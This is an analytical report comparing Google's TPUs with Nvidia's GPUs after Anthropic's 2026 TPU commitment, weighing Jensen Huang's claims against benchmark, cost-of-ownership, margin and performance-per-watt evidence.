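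A bolder article from the news site IO+, *How Anthropic and Google plan to challenge NVIDIA's AI dominance* (2026), described the TPU as a credible alternative to Nvidia's chips and predicted a more competitive market with lower costs. It argued that Broadcom and Google had shown they could build custom chips at the scale the biggest AI companies need, and that others would probably follow if the new TPUs met their performance targets. The prediction that others would follow is reasonable, but the claim about scale was premature, because none of the capacity due from 2027 existed yet. The deal did show that Anthropic, which already ran Claude on TPUs, expected them to work at that scale. IO+ also treated a small fall in Nvidia's shares before the market opened on 7 April as a signal of credible competition, but the main indexes opened about 1% lower that day.

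### The case that Nvidia loses little

Burke called Anthropic's continued use of GPUs and Trainium deliberate hedging, which lets it choose the best chip for each job and avoid depending on one supplier. But a company can keep three suppliers and still give most of its new business to one, and Burke saw a "qualitative shift" towards TPUs in the size of the new commitment.

A better argument for calm was that Nvidia could already sell everything it made. Huang told Patel there was a shortage of GPUs. In a Futurum survey of 831 semiconductor decision-makers in the second half of 2025, 26% named the supply of GPUs and other accelerators as the main limit on expanding data centres, ahead of power and cooling at 23%. If other customers are waiting for every GPU that Anthropic doesn't buy, a TPU order doesn't reduce Nvidia's sales for now. Wallstreetcn found analysts divided at the end of April,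 with some thinking Google's TPU sales could "fundamentally disrupt" Nvidia and others thinking supply was still the bottleneck.

That argument holds only while GPUs are scarce. Huang said that no bottleneck in chip supply lasts more than two or three years, and Anthropic's new TPUs start to arrive in 2027. A shortage also gives customers a reason to adapt their software to TPUs, and those who do may not return to Nvidia when GPUs are easier to get.

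Some investors saw no conflict. After Nvidia's shares fell on 30 April, Barchart's *Should You Buy the Dip in Nvidia Stock Today* (2026) recommended buying them and argued that Google and Amazon make chips to improve the profit margins of their own clouds. This is an odd reason for calm, because the obvious way for an in-house chip to improve a cloud company's margin is to replace one that the company would have bought from Nvidia.

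Google's interests may protect Nvidia more than any of this. Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic's Google-Broadcom Deal* argues that Google wants Anthropic strong enough to advertise Google Cloud but not strong enough to become an independent threat. The article, which Futurum produced with the help of AI, wrongly treats Anthropic as a newcomer to chip design, but its argument about Google doesn't depend on that error. Any AI developer that buys TPUs has to consider that it is relying on a rival.

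The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the idea further in a commentary on Huang's interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He wrote that Google could close most of the software gap with Nvidia by publishing the TPU code libraries it uses internally, but that it would rather use its chips to win in AI than sell them. On this view, Google's own choices are mostly what protect Nvidia from it. Two weeks later Google announced that it would sell TPUs for customers' own data centres, so its reluctance to sell was weakening by the end of the month.

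### Different chips for different work

A third view was that TPUs and GPUs do different jobs and that use of both can grow. Huang told Patel that Nvidia had built "a very different thing" from a TPU. People also use GPUs to simulate molecules and fluids, process business data and do research in particle physics.

Patel objected that Nvidia's $60 billion a quarter comes from AI, not drug research and quantum physics, and that AI consists largely of the matrix multiplications that TPUs are built for. Huang answered that AI methods keep changing. Better manufacturing improves chips by only about 25% a year, he said, so larger gains have to come from new algorithms, and researchers need a fully programmable chip to invent them. His example was mixture-of-experts models, which have specialised sub-networks. He credited such software and system design with most of a fiftyfold gain in energy efficiency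 between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations.

Mowshowitz accepted that GPUs can do many things that TPUs can't but doubted that this matters for a large part of the business. He noted that the fiftyfold gain compares the same task before and after software improvements, not one chip with another. He also cited Google's mixture-of-experts models as proof that TPUs can run them. The TPU's history also supports him, since its basic design survived the arrival of the Transformer. Huang's argument is stronger for a small laboratory that wants to try an unusual design at short notice than for a company that serves one model to millions of people.

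The chips could still complement one another within AI. Burke expected TPUs to have an advantage in running AI agents for many users, and Quinn describes Anthropic's mix of TPUs, Trainium and GPUs as a way to improve performance and reduce dependence on one provider. If Anthropic assigns different work to each chip, Nvidia could keep a large part of its business with Anthropic, but if the same work can move between chips, the three suppliers compete on price for nearly all of it.

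### Huang's reply

Huang spent about 25 minutes of the interview on TPUs, but a heated argument about selling chips to China got most of the attention online. He made five claims about the competition:

- Anthropic is "a unique instance, not a trend", and it accounts for all the growth in both TPUs and Trainium.
- Custom chips save their buyers little, because suppliers such as Broadcom earn margins of about 65% on them, against about 70% for Nvidia.
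- Nvidia's systems do the most work for their total cost of ownership (TCO), meaning everything it costs to buy, house, power and run the hardware.
- They also produce the most tokens per watt, so a data centre with a fixed power supply earns the most revenue with them.
- Nvidia has a much wider reach, with several hundred million GPUs in use and systems in every major cloud that customers can run without having designed them.

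On cost, Huang challenged Google and Amazon to enter their chips in two public benchmarks, InferenceMAX and MLPerf, and complained that neither company would. His first claim, about growth, can only have referred to TPU sales to other companies, because Google runs most of its own AI on TPUs.

Patel asked why Anthropic chose TPUs if Nvidia leads on cost and power. Huang replied that young AI companies needed billions of dollars from their suppliers, more than venture capital firms would provide. Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic used their chips in return. Huang said Nvidia wasn't in a position to do the same at the time, called it "my miss" and promised not to repeat it.

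If Huang is right, Anthropic's choice is weak evidence about the quality of TPUs. But he is also conceding that a supplier with a worse chip can win a very large customer by investing early. His explanation fits Anthropic's original choice better than the April deal. By then Nvidia had reportedly invested $10 billion in Anthropic, yet Anthropic still made its largest compute commitment to date in TPUs. Mowshowitz attributes this to the great deal of work Anthropic had already done to adapt to the other chips. Google was also still buying Anthropic's shares, so its investment may have influenced Anthropic again.

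Huang and Patel's most basic disagreement was about who Nvidia's customers are. Patel said that five cloud giants provide 60% of Nvidia's revenue and have the engineers to do without CUDA. Huang replied that those companies mostly rent the GPUs to outside customers, including tens of thousands of AI companies that want the most widely available chip. He said that even the leading laboratories need Nvidia's help, and that its engineers often double the speed of their software. Patel suspected that a few laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI use most of the rented computing, but Huang rejected the premise. If Patel is right, one exceptional customer could be a large part of the market, whereas losing it would hardly matter if thousands of companies share the demand.

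Mowshowitz called Huang an "unreliable narrator" who makes self-serving arguments but usually avoids provably false claims, and said that Huang mostly avoided them in the interview. On TPUs, Mowshowitz thought that Nvidia had real advantages and that Huang was "overplaying his hand a bit". He was much harsher about Huang's statement that Nvidia allocates scarce GPUs mainly in the order that customers place their orders, which he did not believe. Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares and would profit if Huang were right, which makes his criticism more credible, but he had no inside information about chip costs or allocation.

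### What would settle the argument

Nvidia's sales alone aren't enough to judge these claims while GPUs are scarce, because a company that sells everything it makes will report growing revenue whether or not its rivals are gaining ground. Prices and contracts are better evidence.

| Claim | Who made it | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The deal opens a wider market for TPUs | Burke, IO+ | Whether other large AI developers sign binding TPU contracts and then use the chips |
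| Anthropic is an exception | Huang | How much of the growth in outside TPU sales comes from other customers |
| Custom chips save little | Huang | What buyers pay for complete systems that do the same work, and which parts of the price each margin covers |
| Nvidia leads on total cost | Huang | Tests of the same model at the same response speed, using the prices that customers really pay |
| Nvidia leads per watt | Huang | The same tests, with power measured for the whole data centre |
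| Nvidia's wider reach protects it | Huang | The share of its revenue from customers who could not practically switch to TPUs |
| TPU orders cost Nvidia nothing during a shortage | Some analysts cited by Wallstreetcn | Nvidia's prices and gross margin once supply catches up with demand |
| The chips suit different work | Huang, and in part Burke | Whether companies with both kinds keep separate work on each or move it to the cheaper one |

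## Are TPUs cheaper than Nvidia GPUs for the same work?

Running finished models usually costs less per token on Google's Ironwood TPU than on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to the public benchmark that Huang challenged Google to enter. The saving varies widely with the model, the response speed and the Nvidia system, and in some tests Nvidia is cheaper. Training costs are less certain because the main estimate depends on an assumption about how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips. The public evidence for Google's newer TPU 8t and 8i is limited to specifications and forecasts, while companies have already published test results for their rival, Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

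Nearly all the cost figures come from SemiAnalysis, which sells its cost models to investors and chip buyers. They are estimates, because the largest customers negotiate prices privately.

### What an hour of computing costs

Total cost of ownership includes the chips, memory, networking and other hardware, as well as the building, electricity, interest on borrowed money and software engineers. Dividing the total by the number of chips and the hours each will run gives an hourly cost per chip.

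Anthropic's 2025 order for a million Ironwoods shows roughly how much each part contributes. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, with Xie and Nishball, estimated in *TPUv7* (2025) that Anthropic would buy 400,000 from Broadcom for about $10 billion and rent 600,000 more from Google for about $42 billion. The purchase comes to $25,000 for each TPU and its share of the rack, or 57 cents an hour over five years of continuous use. The estimated rent is $1.60 an hour, at which $42 billion also pays for five years. The difference of about a dollar an hour covers the building, power, financing, day-to-day running and Google's profit.

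If Anthropic borrowed the $25,000 at 9%, the rate on Broadcom's notes, and repaid it over five years, interest would add about 14 cents an hour to the chip's cost. Retiring the chip after four years instead of five would add the same amount. Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost. A chip that draws two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, uses 16 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

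TPUs save money on networking because their direct links need fewer switches and ports, although some of the optical parts are expensive.

Software labour is mostly a fixed cost, so the cost per chip falls as a company runs more chips. A team that costs $200 million a year adds about 2 cents an hour to the cost of each TPU if the company runs a million of them, but $2.28 an hour if it runs 10,000, which would cancel any saving on the hardware. TPUs can therefore be cheaper for Anthropic and more expensive for a smaller company that already has working GPU code.

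### SemiAnalysis' comparison of November 2025

To compare the cost of chips, we need to know how much useful work each does in an hour as well as its hourly cost. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips, so only a fraction of their peak speed goes into useful calculations. Engineers call this fraction utilisation. The cost per unit of useful work is the hourly cost divided by the product of peak speed and utilisation.

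Patel and colleagues used this method to compare Ironwood with the GB200 and GB300, Nvidia systems that join 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. They estimated that an Ironwood costs Google about 44% less per hour than a GB200 costs its owner. Anthropic pays more than Google because Google adds a profit, but its hourly price of $1.60 was up to 30% below the cost of a GB200 and 41% below that of a GB300. These percentages imply hourly costs of about $2.29 and $2.71 for the two Nvidia systems.

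Ironwood's peak speed is about 10% lower than the GB300's, at 4.6 petaflops (million billion operations per second) in 8-bit arithmetic against about 5. The source assumes that training uses 30% of peak speed on the GB300, which it calls a good rule of thumb for GPUs, and 40% for Anthropic on TPUs. The GB300 then delivers 1.5 useful petaflops for $2.71, or $1.81 per petaflop, while Ironwood delivers 1.84 for $1.60, or 87 cents per petaflop. On these assumptions, Anthropic's training calculations cost about 52% less on TPUs.

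The article also gives break-even points of 15% for Google and 19% for Anthropic, so readers who doubt the 40% figure can compare a different number with those.

| Utilisation on Ironwood | Google's cost compared with a GB300 at 30% | Anthropic's cost compared with a GB300 at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | the same | 27% higher |
| 19% | 21% lower | the same |
| 30% | 50% lower | 37% lower |
| 40% | 62% lower | 52% lower |

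Most of the estimated advantage comes from the lower hourly cost, since Anthropic would save 37% even if both chips reached 30% of their peak speed. The rest depends on Anthropic using TPUs better than a typical company uses GPUs. Patel and colleagues expect this because Anthropic employs former Google compiler experts and because Nvidia calculates peak speed at a clock rate that its chips can't sustain. Even in tests designed to maximise speed, Blackwell reached only between 70% and 80% of its advertised peak. These are good reasons to expect some difference, but the 40% figure for TPUs is still a guess about a private company's software, and a well-run laboratory might also do better than 30% on GPUs.

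The estimated hourly costs of the GPUs have also changed. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, July 2026) gives later SemiAnalysis estimates of $1.84 for the GB200 and $2.36 for the GB300, for a company that owns and operates them. The TPU's $1.60 is only 13% and 32% lower than these, and the saving on training at equal utilisation shrinks from 37% to about 26%. The two sets of estimates may assume different kinds of buyers, and the price of TPUs may also have fallen, so 26% isn't a better estimate than 37%, but the difference shows how much the saving depends on the price assumed for the GPUs.

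The $1.60 is also a special price. Patel and colleagues expected Google to give Anthropic "sweetheart pricing" because Anthropic orders so much and helps Google improve its hardware and software. They estimated that Google would still earn a higher profit margin on this deal than cloud companies earn on most large GPU deals, so the low price doesn't depend on a subsidy from Google.

By contrast, a test published the same week by the independent firm Artificial Analysis found that TPU v6e, the generation before Ironwood, gave one-fifth the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues objected that the test used Google's list price of $2.70 an hour, far more than any major customer pays, and public software that was only a couple of months old. Both objections are fair for Anthropic, which negotiates its own prices and writes its own software. But a small company renting TPUs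 at the time would have paid close to the list price and had to use the public software.

### Google enters the public tests

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceMAX, one of the two benchmarks that Huang challenged Google and Amazon to enter. It had already renamed the benchmark InferenceX by February, according to *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026). The benchmark runs published AI models on different chips and combines the speeds with SemiAnalysis' cost estimates to get a cost per token.

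A chip's cost per token depends heavily on how fast each user gets an answer, because serving many users at once is cheaper but makes each of them wait longer. InferenceX therefore tests chips at a range of speeds, and a chip can be cheaper than a rival at one speed and more expensive at another.

Huang's complaint was fair in April, but Google entered in September. That month, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published the first independent Ironwood results in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They ran the open model Qwen3.5 in 8-bit arithmetic on Ironwood and on the B200 and B300, Blackwell GPUs in smaller servers. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost 18.1 cents on Ironwood, 22.2 cents on the B200 and 27.6 cents on the B300.

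Ironwood was cheaper than Nvidia's B200 for the same work because it cost 30% less per hour and processed only about 14% fewer tokens at 100 tokens a second per user. The published ratios imply that owning and running an Ironwood chip costs a large laboratory about $1.21 an hour, compared with about $1.73 for a B200.

Its biggest lead came at 20 tokens a second per user, where it delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. But users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. The B200 was cheaper in a small part of the range, at a median response time of about 30 seconds.

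The September test also left out some of Nvidia's advantages. To keep the comparison even, neither side used speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Nor did they use disaggregated serving, which uses separate groups of chips to process the prompt and generate the answer. Nvidia's customers could already use both techniques, while Google hadn't finished adapting them for outside TPU users. When the testers let a GB300 rack use disaggregated serving, it gave about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times. Nvidia also led in 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood doesn't support, though using 4-bit numbers reduced the model's quality somewhat.

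Software can matter more than any of these price differences. SemiAnalysis measured about 1,000, 8,000 and 14,000 tokens a second from the same B300 GPU, depending on the software techniques used. At a fixed hourly cost, the fastest setup cuts the cost per token by a factor of about 14 compared with the slowest.

TPU software had improved by November, when Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, published results from AgentX. This part of InferenceX replays long sessions of coding agents, which resemble much of what Anthropic sells. They tested four models:

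- On Qwen3.5, with disaggregated serving, Ironwood beat the GB300 at every speed when both used 8-bit arithmetic.
- On GLM-5.2, Ironwood gave 1.2 to 2.7 times the tokens per dollar of the B200, the B300 and AMD's MI355X in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia was still cheaper with 4-bit numbers, at some loss of accuracy.
- On Kimi K3, it roughly matched the GB300 and gave 1.15 to 2.5 times the tokens per dollar of the other Nvidia and AMD systems.
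- On Meta's Muse Spark Open, which Meta designed with GPUs in mind, the testers called its cost "competitive".

Nvidia quickly submitted new 4-bit results for the GB300 on Qwen3.5. Shan and colleagues call the 4-bit comparison a draw in one place but write elsewhere that Nvidia's first response was still 1.64 times worse per dollar. They think Nvidia could regain a slight lead with more work on its software.

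These results contradict Huang's claim that no platform offers better performance for its total cost. They come from the test he recommended, so Nvidia can't easily object to the choice of test. However, SemiAnalysis supplies the prices as well as the measurements, and a customer with a large Nvidia discount could find Nvidia's GPUs cheaper for the same work. Google's engineers and specialist software firms also spent months tuning a handful of models for the TPU, and models whose matrices don't fit the chip's 256-by-256 grid may do worse. Trainium's results were still pending in November, so that half of Huang's challenge remained unanswered.

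### What MLPerf adds

Huang also named MLPerf, a set of tests run by MLCommons, an industry consortium that Google helped found. Google entered its Trillium chip (TPU v6e) in the April 2025 inference round but no TPU in the next two inference rounds, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. In one training round, Google entered Trillium only in the image-generation test, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*.

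Google returned to the MLPerf training tests on 16 November 2026 with ten results from Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs, both of which it rents to customers (Google, 2026). Writing for Nvidia in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) said the company's platform had won every training test and was the only one with results in all of them. In *MLPerf Training v6.1*, the hardware journalist Andreas Schilling (2026) described Google as keeping pace.

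MLPerf training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy. A company can cut that time by using more chips, so the fastest system may not be the cheapest. We can estimate the cost by multiplying the time by the number of chips and the hourly cost of each. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that, in an earlier round, Nvidia trained the DeepSeek-V3 test model in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs in GB200 racks. That is 276 GPU-hours, or about $510 at $1.84 an hour. The same calculation for a TPU system would show which was cheaper, if it trained the same model to the same accuracy and the hourly costs were right.

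MLPerf is harder to use for this comparison because companies choose which tests to run. The Decoder noted in April that Nvidia highlighted its records on the newest models with up to 288 GPUs, while AMD compared itself with eight-GPU Nvidia servers and skipped some of those models.

### How much can a buyer save if Broadcom earns 65%?

Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang that a rival chip only needs to be "not more than 70% worse" than Nvidia's, because Nvidia keeps about 70% of the price. If a GPU costs $30 to make and sells for $100, a company that could get its own chip for $30 would break even if that chip did 30% as much work as the GPU.

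But at the 65% margin that Huang attributed to suppliers such as Broadcom, a chip that costs $30 to make sells for $30 divided by 0.35, or about $86. That is 14% less than a $100 GPU, so the chip has to do at least 86% of the GPU's work to match it on cost for the same work. On these numbers Huang is right that custom chips save little, but small changes in them would change the savings a lot.

| Assumption about the custom chip | Price to the buyer | Compared with a $100 GPU |
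|---|---|---|
| Costs $30 to make, Broadcom keeps 65% | $86 | 14% cheaper |
| Costs $30, Broadcom keeps 50% | $60 | 40% cheaper |
| Costs $30, Broadcom keeps 65%, Google then keeps 20% | $107 | 7% more expensive |
| Costs $30, Broadcom keeps 50%, Google then keeps 20% | $75 | 25% cheaper |
| Costs $20, Broadcom keeps 65% | $57 | 43% cheaper |
| Costs $40, Broadcom keeps 65% | $114 | 14% more expensive |

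Huang also rounded Nvidia's margin down. It was about 75% in the quarter before the deal, and at that margin a GPU that costs $30 to make sells for $120. A custom chip at $86 would then save 29%, about twice the saving at Huang's margin.

A bigger problem is that the two companies' margins apply to different things. Patel, Xie and Nishball write that Nvidia earns its margin on the whole system, including processors, switches, memory and cables, whereas Broadcom earns a high margin mainly on the TPU silicon. If half of the $30 goes on the chip, at a 65% margin, and half on other parts that Broadcom passes on at 10%, the system would sell for about $60, and Broadcom's overall margin would be about 50%. Huang could therefore be right about Broadcom's margin on chips and still greatly underestimate the saving on a finished rack.

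SemiAnalysis' cost estimates fit that explanation better than they fit Huang's 14%. Its *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's own cost for an Ironwood at $1.03 an hour, 44% below the July figure for a GB200. A 14% saving on hardware couldn't produce a gap that large, because hardware is only part of the hourly cost. If the estimates are roughly right, Google must pay a much lower overall margin than Nvidia's customers do, have cheaper hardware to begin with, or both.

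Google's margin depends on how a customer gets the chips. On the November 2025 estimates, Google would have kept about a fifth of Anthropic's rent. For a lab that buys its TPUs outright, the September figures imply that the customer pays about 18 cents an hour more than Google does, or 15% of the customer's cost. This difference may be one reason Anthropic now leases hardware through Broadcom as well as renting it in Google's cloud. Google's margin also gives it some room to cut prices if Nvidia does.

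Nvidia has much more room to cut prices. In Huang's example, it could lower its price from $100 to $86, match the custom chip and still keep a 65% margin. Patel, Xie and Nishball argue that Nvidia prefers to help its largest customers pay for GPUs by investing in them, which leaves the official price unchanged. They calculated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips this way before using a single TPU. That overstates the saving, because Nvidia received shares in return for its investment. But a customer that never uses TPUs can still save money by threatening to buy them.

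### TPU 8t and 8i against Vera Rubin

Anthropic's new TPUs start arriving in 2027, so they will compete with Nvidia's Vera Rubin rather than Blackwell. Each Rubin GPU is far more powerful than either of Google's new chips. Tom's Hardware lists 35 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic for Rubin in training, compared with 12.6 for TPU 8t and 10.1 for TPU 8i. Rubin also reads its memory at 22 terabytes a second, about two and a half times as fast as TPU 8i.

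Rubin is also more expensive, at an estimated $3.57 an hour in SemiAnalysis' July figures. At equal utilisation, TPU 8t would have to cost about $1.29 an hour to match Rubin's cost for training arithmetic, and TPU 8i about $1.40 to match its cost for memory speed, which often limits inference. Ironwood costs a laboratory about $1.21 an hour, so TPU 8t could cost only about 6% more than Ironwood, and TPU 8i about 15% more, before Rubin became cheaper. If Anthropic really gets 40% utilisation from TPUs and would get 30% from Rubin, the break-even price for TPU 8t rises to about $1.71 an hour.

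Both Google chips use HBM3E, an older memory than Rubin's HBM4, which Tom's Hardware interprets as a deliberate trade-off to reduce cost and improve manufacturing yield. Even so, these TPUs seem to have a smaller price advantage over Rubin than Ironwood has over Blackwell.

Early tests of Rubin support this. In July, the cloud company CoreWeave published results for DeepSeek R1, an older model, on a pre-production rack. SemiAnalysis had not verified the results, but combined them with its own cost estimates and found Rubin about 1.5 times cheaper per token than the GB200 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about three times cheaper at 200 to 250. Nvidia then reported that Rubin achieved up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput in September's MLPerf inference tests. Rubin costs about 51% more per hour than the GB300, so in Nvidia's best case it delivers about 2.4 times as many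 tokens per dollar. Ironwood's lead over the GB300 is far smaller, so Google needs a similar jump from TPU 8i.

Ibarra and colleagues forecast in September that TPU 8i would be competitive with Rubin, mainly because it supports 4-bit arithmetic, where Nvidia had kept its lead over Ironwood. They plan to test TPU 8i against Nvidia's chips with 4-bit numbers on both sides. That test won't show what Anthropic pays to run Claude, because the software and prices are private. Anthropic can compare the costs itself, since it runs Claude on both TPUs and GPUs. Its decision to order so many more TPUs is therefore some evidence that they are cheaper for its work, although Google's investment and the shortage of GPUs may also have influenced the choice.

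## Do TPUs do more work per watt?

In 8-bit arithmetic, Google's Ironwood TPU does about as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, going by published specifications. Nvidia leads in 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood doesn't support. The comparison between Google's eighth-generation TPUs and Nvidia's Vera Rubin is less clear, because Google hasn't defined the efficiency gain it claims for its new chips. Both companies mostly compare a new chip with their own previous one, so the large multiples they advertise don't show how TPUs compare with GPUs.

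### Why power limits AI companies

A data centre can draw only as much electricity as its grid connection and power supply allow. Huang told Patel that he worries more about energy than about chip shortages, because energy supply takes longer to expand than chip capacity. Vahdat calls power "a binding constraint" in today's data centres.

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues described power as Google's main bottleneck in deploying TPUs too, partly because signing a contract with a new data-centre supplier could take up to three years. Google got round this by guaranteeing the rent of a smaller cloud company, Fluidstack, at sites owned by cryptocurrency miners, who already had electrical connections.

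When a site can't get more power, performance per watt determines how many tokens its owner can sell. In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues estimated that Vera Rubin produces 96,446 output tokens a second per megawatt when each user gets 300 a second. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site could serve about 320,000 users at once. The older GB300 produces less than a fifth as many tokens per megawatt at that speed, so the same site could serve about 60,000. This is an extreme case, because 300 tokens a second is close to the GB300's top speed, but it explains Huang's interest in performance per watt.

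Work per watt also affects how much computing Anthropic gets from its deal, which is specified in gigawatts. If Google's new TPUs do twice as much work per watt as Ironwood, 3.5 gigawatts of them will do as much work as 7 gigawatts of Ironwood.

### What a gigawatt costs

One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity. That costs about $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour, or $701 million at $80. Broadcom estimates that the chips and rack parts cost $20–30 billion per gigawatt, which is $4–6 billion a year when spread over five years. Electricity at $60 costs only 9–13% as much per year as the hardware.

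Suppose one chip does 20% more work per watt than another, and the hardware costs the same per unit of work. A company with plenty of power that needs a fixed amount of computing would save a sixth of its electricity bill, or about $88 million a year per gigawatt. A company limited to one gigawatt could instead sell 20% more tokens. If its site earned $10 billion a year and its hardware cost $5 billion, it would earn another $2 billion and spend another $1 billion on hardware. The net gain of $1 billion is more than ten times the electricity saving, so efficiency is valuable mainly because power connections are scarce.

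Scarce power can even make the more expensive chip the better choice. In the September test by Ibarra and colleagues, the cheaper Ironwood produced about 14% fewer tokens than Nvidia's B200 at 100 tokens a second per user. The AI chip website XPU.pub reports that Ironwood needs about as much power as Blackwell. If so, a site with no spare power would produce more tokens with B200s. The extra tokens would cover the B200's higher cost if they sold for more than about 47 cents per million, roughly twice what they cost to produce.

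### Three meanings of performance per watt

The simplest measure is a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its rated power. Google's launch announcement for its TPU, *Ironwood* (2025), uses thermal design power, which is roughly the heat the cooling system must remove when the chip is working hard. By this measure, Ironwood and Blackwell are about level in 8-bit arithmetic, since XPU.pub finds that they have similar peak speeds and power needs. Blackwell is well ahead in 4-bit arithmetic.

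Peak arithmetic per watt measures only the chip's efficiency. A data centre also powers ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling, and it loses some electricity in conversion. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* says that only about 60% of the electricity from the grid may do useful AI work. A chip that is 20% more efficient than its rival would lose that advantage if its data centre put 60% of its electricity to useful work and the rival's put 80%.

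Google expects to get more work per watt by designing its chips, networks and data centres together. Vahdat says that TPUs save power because their network connections are on the same chip as the processor, and that Google's data centres deliver six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years ago.

Published figures allow a rough comparison of whole systems. Google says a pod of 9,216 Ironwoods needs nearly 10 megawatts, or about 920 chips per megawatt. SemiAnalysis' July estimates for Vera Rubin imply about 300 GPUs per megawatt. At 350 tokens a second per user, the estimated output is 70,703 tokens a second per megawatt. Each GPU must produce about 237 of those, since it costs $3.57 an hour and a million output tokens cost $4.18.

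| Per megawatt | Ironwood | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 920 | about 300 |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 4.25 exaflops | about 5.2 exaflops, if half the 4-bit speed |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | no native support | about 10.4 exaflops |
| Memory speed | about 6.8 million GB/s | about 6.6 million GB/s |

Per megawatt, Vera Rubin leads Ironwood by about 20% in 8-bit arithmetic and has no lead in memory speed, so Ironwood looks much closer to Rubin than it does per chip. However, the estimate for Rubin covers all the power a site must provide, including cooling, and Google doesn't specify what its 10 megawatts cover. If they leave out cooling, Ironwood's per-megawatt figures are too high.

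Tokens per watt on a real model is the measure closest to what a customer cares about. It depends on the software, how well the model fits the chip, and the response speed each user gets. Meta's Llama 3 8B can use at most half of Ironwood's multipliers for part of its work, because its matrices are too narrow to fill the chip's multiplier grid. In the September test, an Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens a second at 20 tokens a second per user, about 5% more than a B200, but it fell behind the B200 at 100 tokens a second per user. If both chips draw the same power, Ironwood processes more tokens per watt than the B200 at the slower speed and fewer at the faster one.

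Even "tokens per megawatt" can be calculated in different ways. InferenceX normally divides output tokens by the power of the GPUs that generate the answers. CoreWeave's July test of Vera Rubin also counted the power of the GPUs that process the prompts, so Ibarra and colleagues had to recalculate their own results before comparing them. CoreWeave's test used about 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, so counting input tokens as well would have made the result about nine times as high.

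### What the makers claim

| Chip | Claimed gain per watt | Compared with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 2 times | Trillium, the previous TPU | Peak 8-bit arithmetic per watt of design power |
| TPU 8t and 8i | up to 2 times | Ironwood | Not defined |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | up to 50 times | Hopper | Tokens per megawatt at fast response speeds |
| Vera Rubin | up to 10 times | Blackwell | Tokens per megawatt on mixture-of-experts models |
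| Vera Rubin | up to 30 times | GB300 | Tokens per megawatt in coding-agent sessions |

Some of Google's gains may come from changes in number format. Earlier TPUs emulated 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in software, while Ironwood supports it natively, so a comparison in that format favours Ironwood. Google says Ironwood is nearly 30 times as power-efficient as its first cloud TPU, from 2018, which also lacked native support for that format.

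The same doubt applies to the eighth generation, which added native 4-bit arithmetic. Vahdat claims up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt, as do Gupta and Mugazambi, but none of them defines performance. If they compared peak 4-bit speed on the new chips with 8-bit speed on Ironwood, the lower precision could account for the whole gain. TPU 8t would then reach about 8.5 exaflops per megawatt at 4 bits, less than Vera Rubin's 10.4.

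If Google compared the chips in the same format, TPU 8t would reach about 17 exaflops and beat Rubin easily. But it would then have to draw about a third less power than Ironwood while doing more arithmetic and having more memory, so the lower figure seems more plausible. Google may instead have measured real workloads, in which case both calculations are wrong.

Using data from working machines, Google Cloud found in January 2026 that Ironwood's carbon emissions per operation were 3.7 times lower than TPU v5p's. This is better evidence than a specification sheet, but the figure includes emissions from manufacturing the hardware, so it doesn't measure energy efficiency alone.

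Nvidia usually reports tokens per megawatt on real models, which is more useful than peak arithmetic, but its results vary widely with the model and the response speed. In *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*, written for Nvidia in February 2026, Eassa reported that the GB300 delivers up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt. For newer models, Nvidia later reported gains of up to 25 times on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20 on GLM5.1 and 10 on Kimi K2.6. The company calls performance per watt "a metric that can't be gamed", but its best-case gains for the same two generations range from 10 to 50 times.

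The age of the software also affects these comparisons. Nvidia says software alone improved performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in a month, so an old baseline can make a new chip look far better than it is. CoreWeave's test matched Nvidia's promise of a tenfold gain for Vera Rubin over Blackwell, but it compared Rubin with results from a GB200 running 2025 software. Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 with July 2026 software at up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as many at 200.

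Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, from August 2026, reports the largest gain for Rubin. Nvidia ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, in which the text a model must keep in memory can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Rubin's larger and faster memory should help more with this work than with the short prompts in CoreWeave's test. But the 30-fold gain is the best result across a range of speeds, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the measurements when Nvidia published them.

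### Are TPUs three to five times as efficient?

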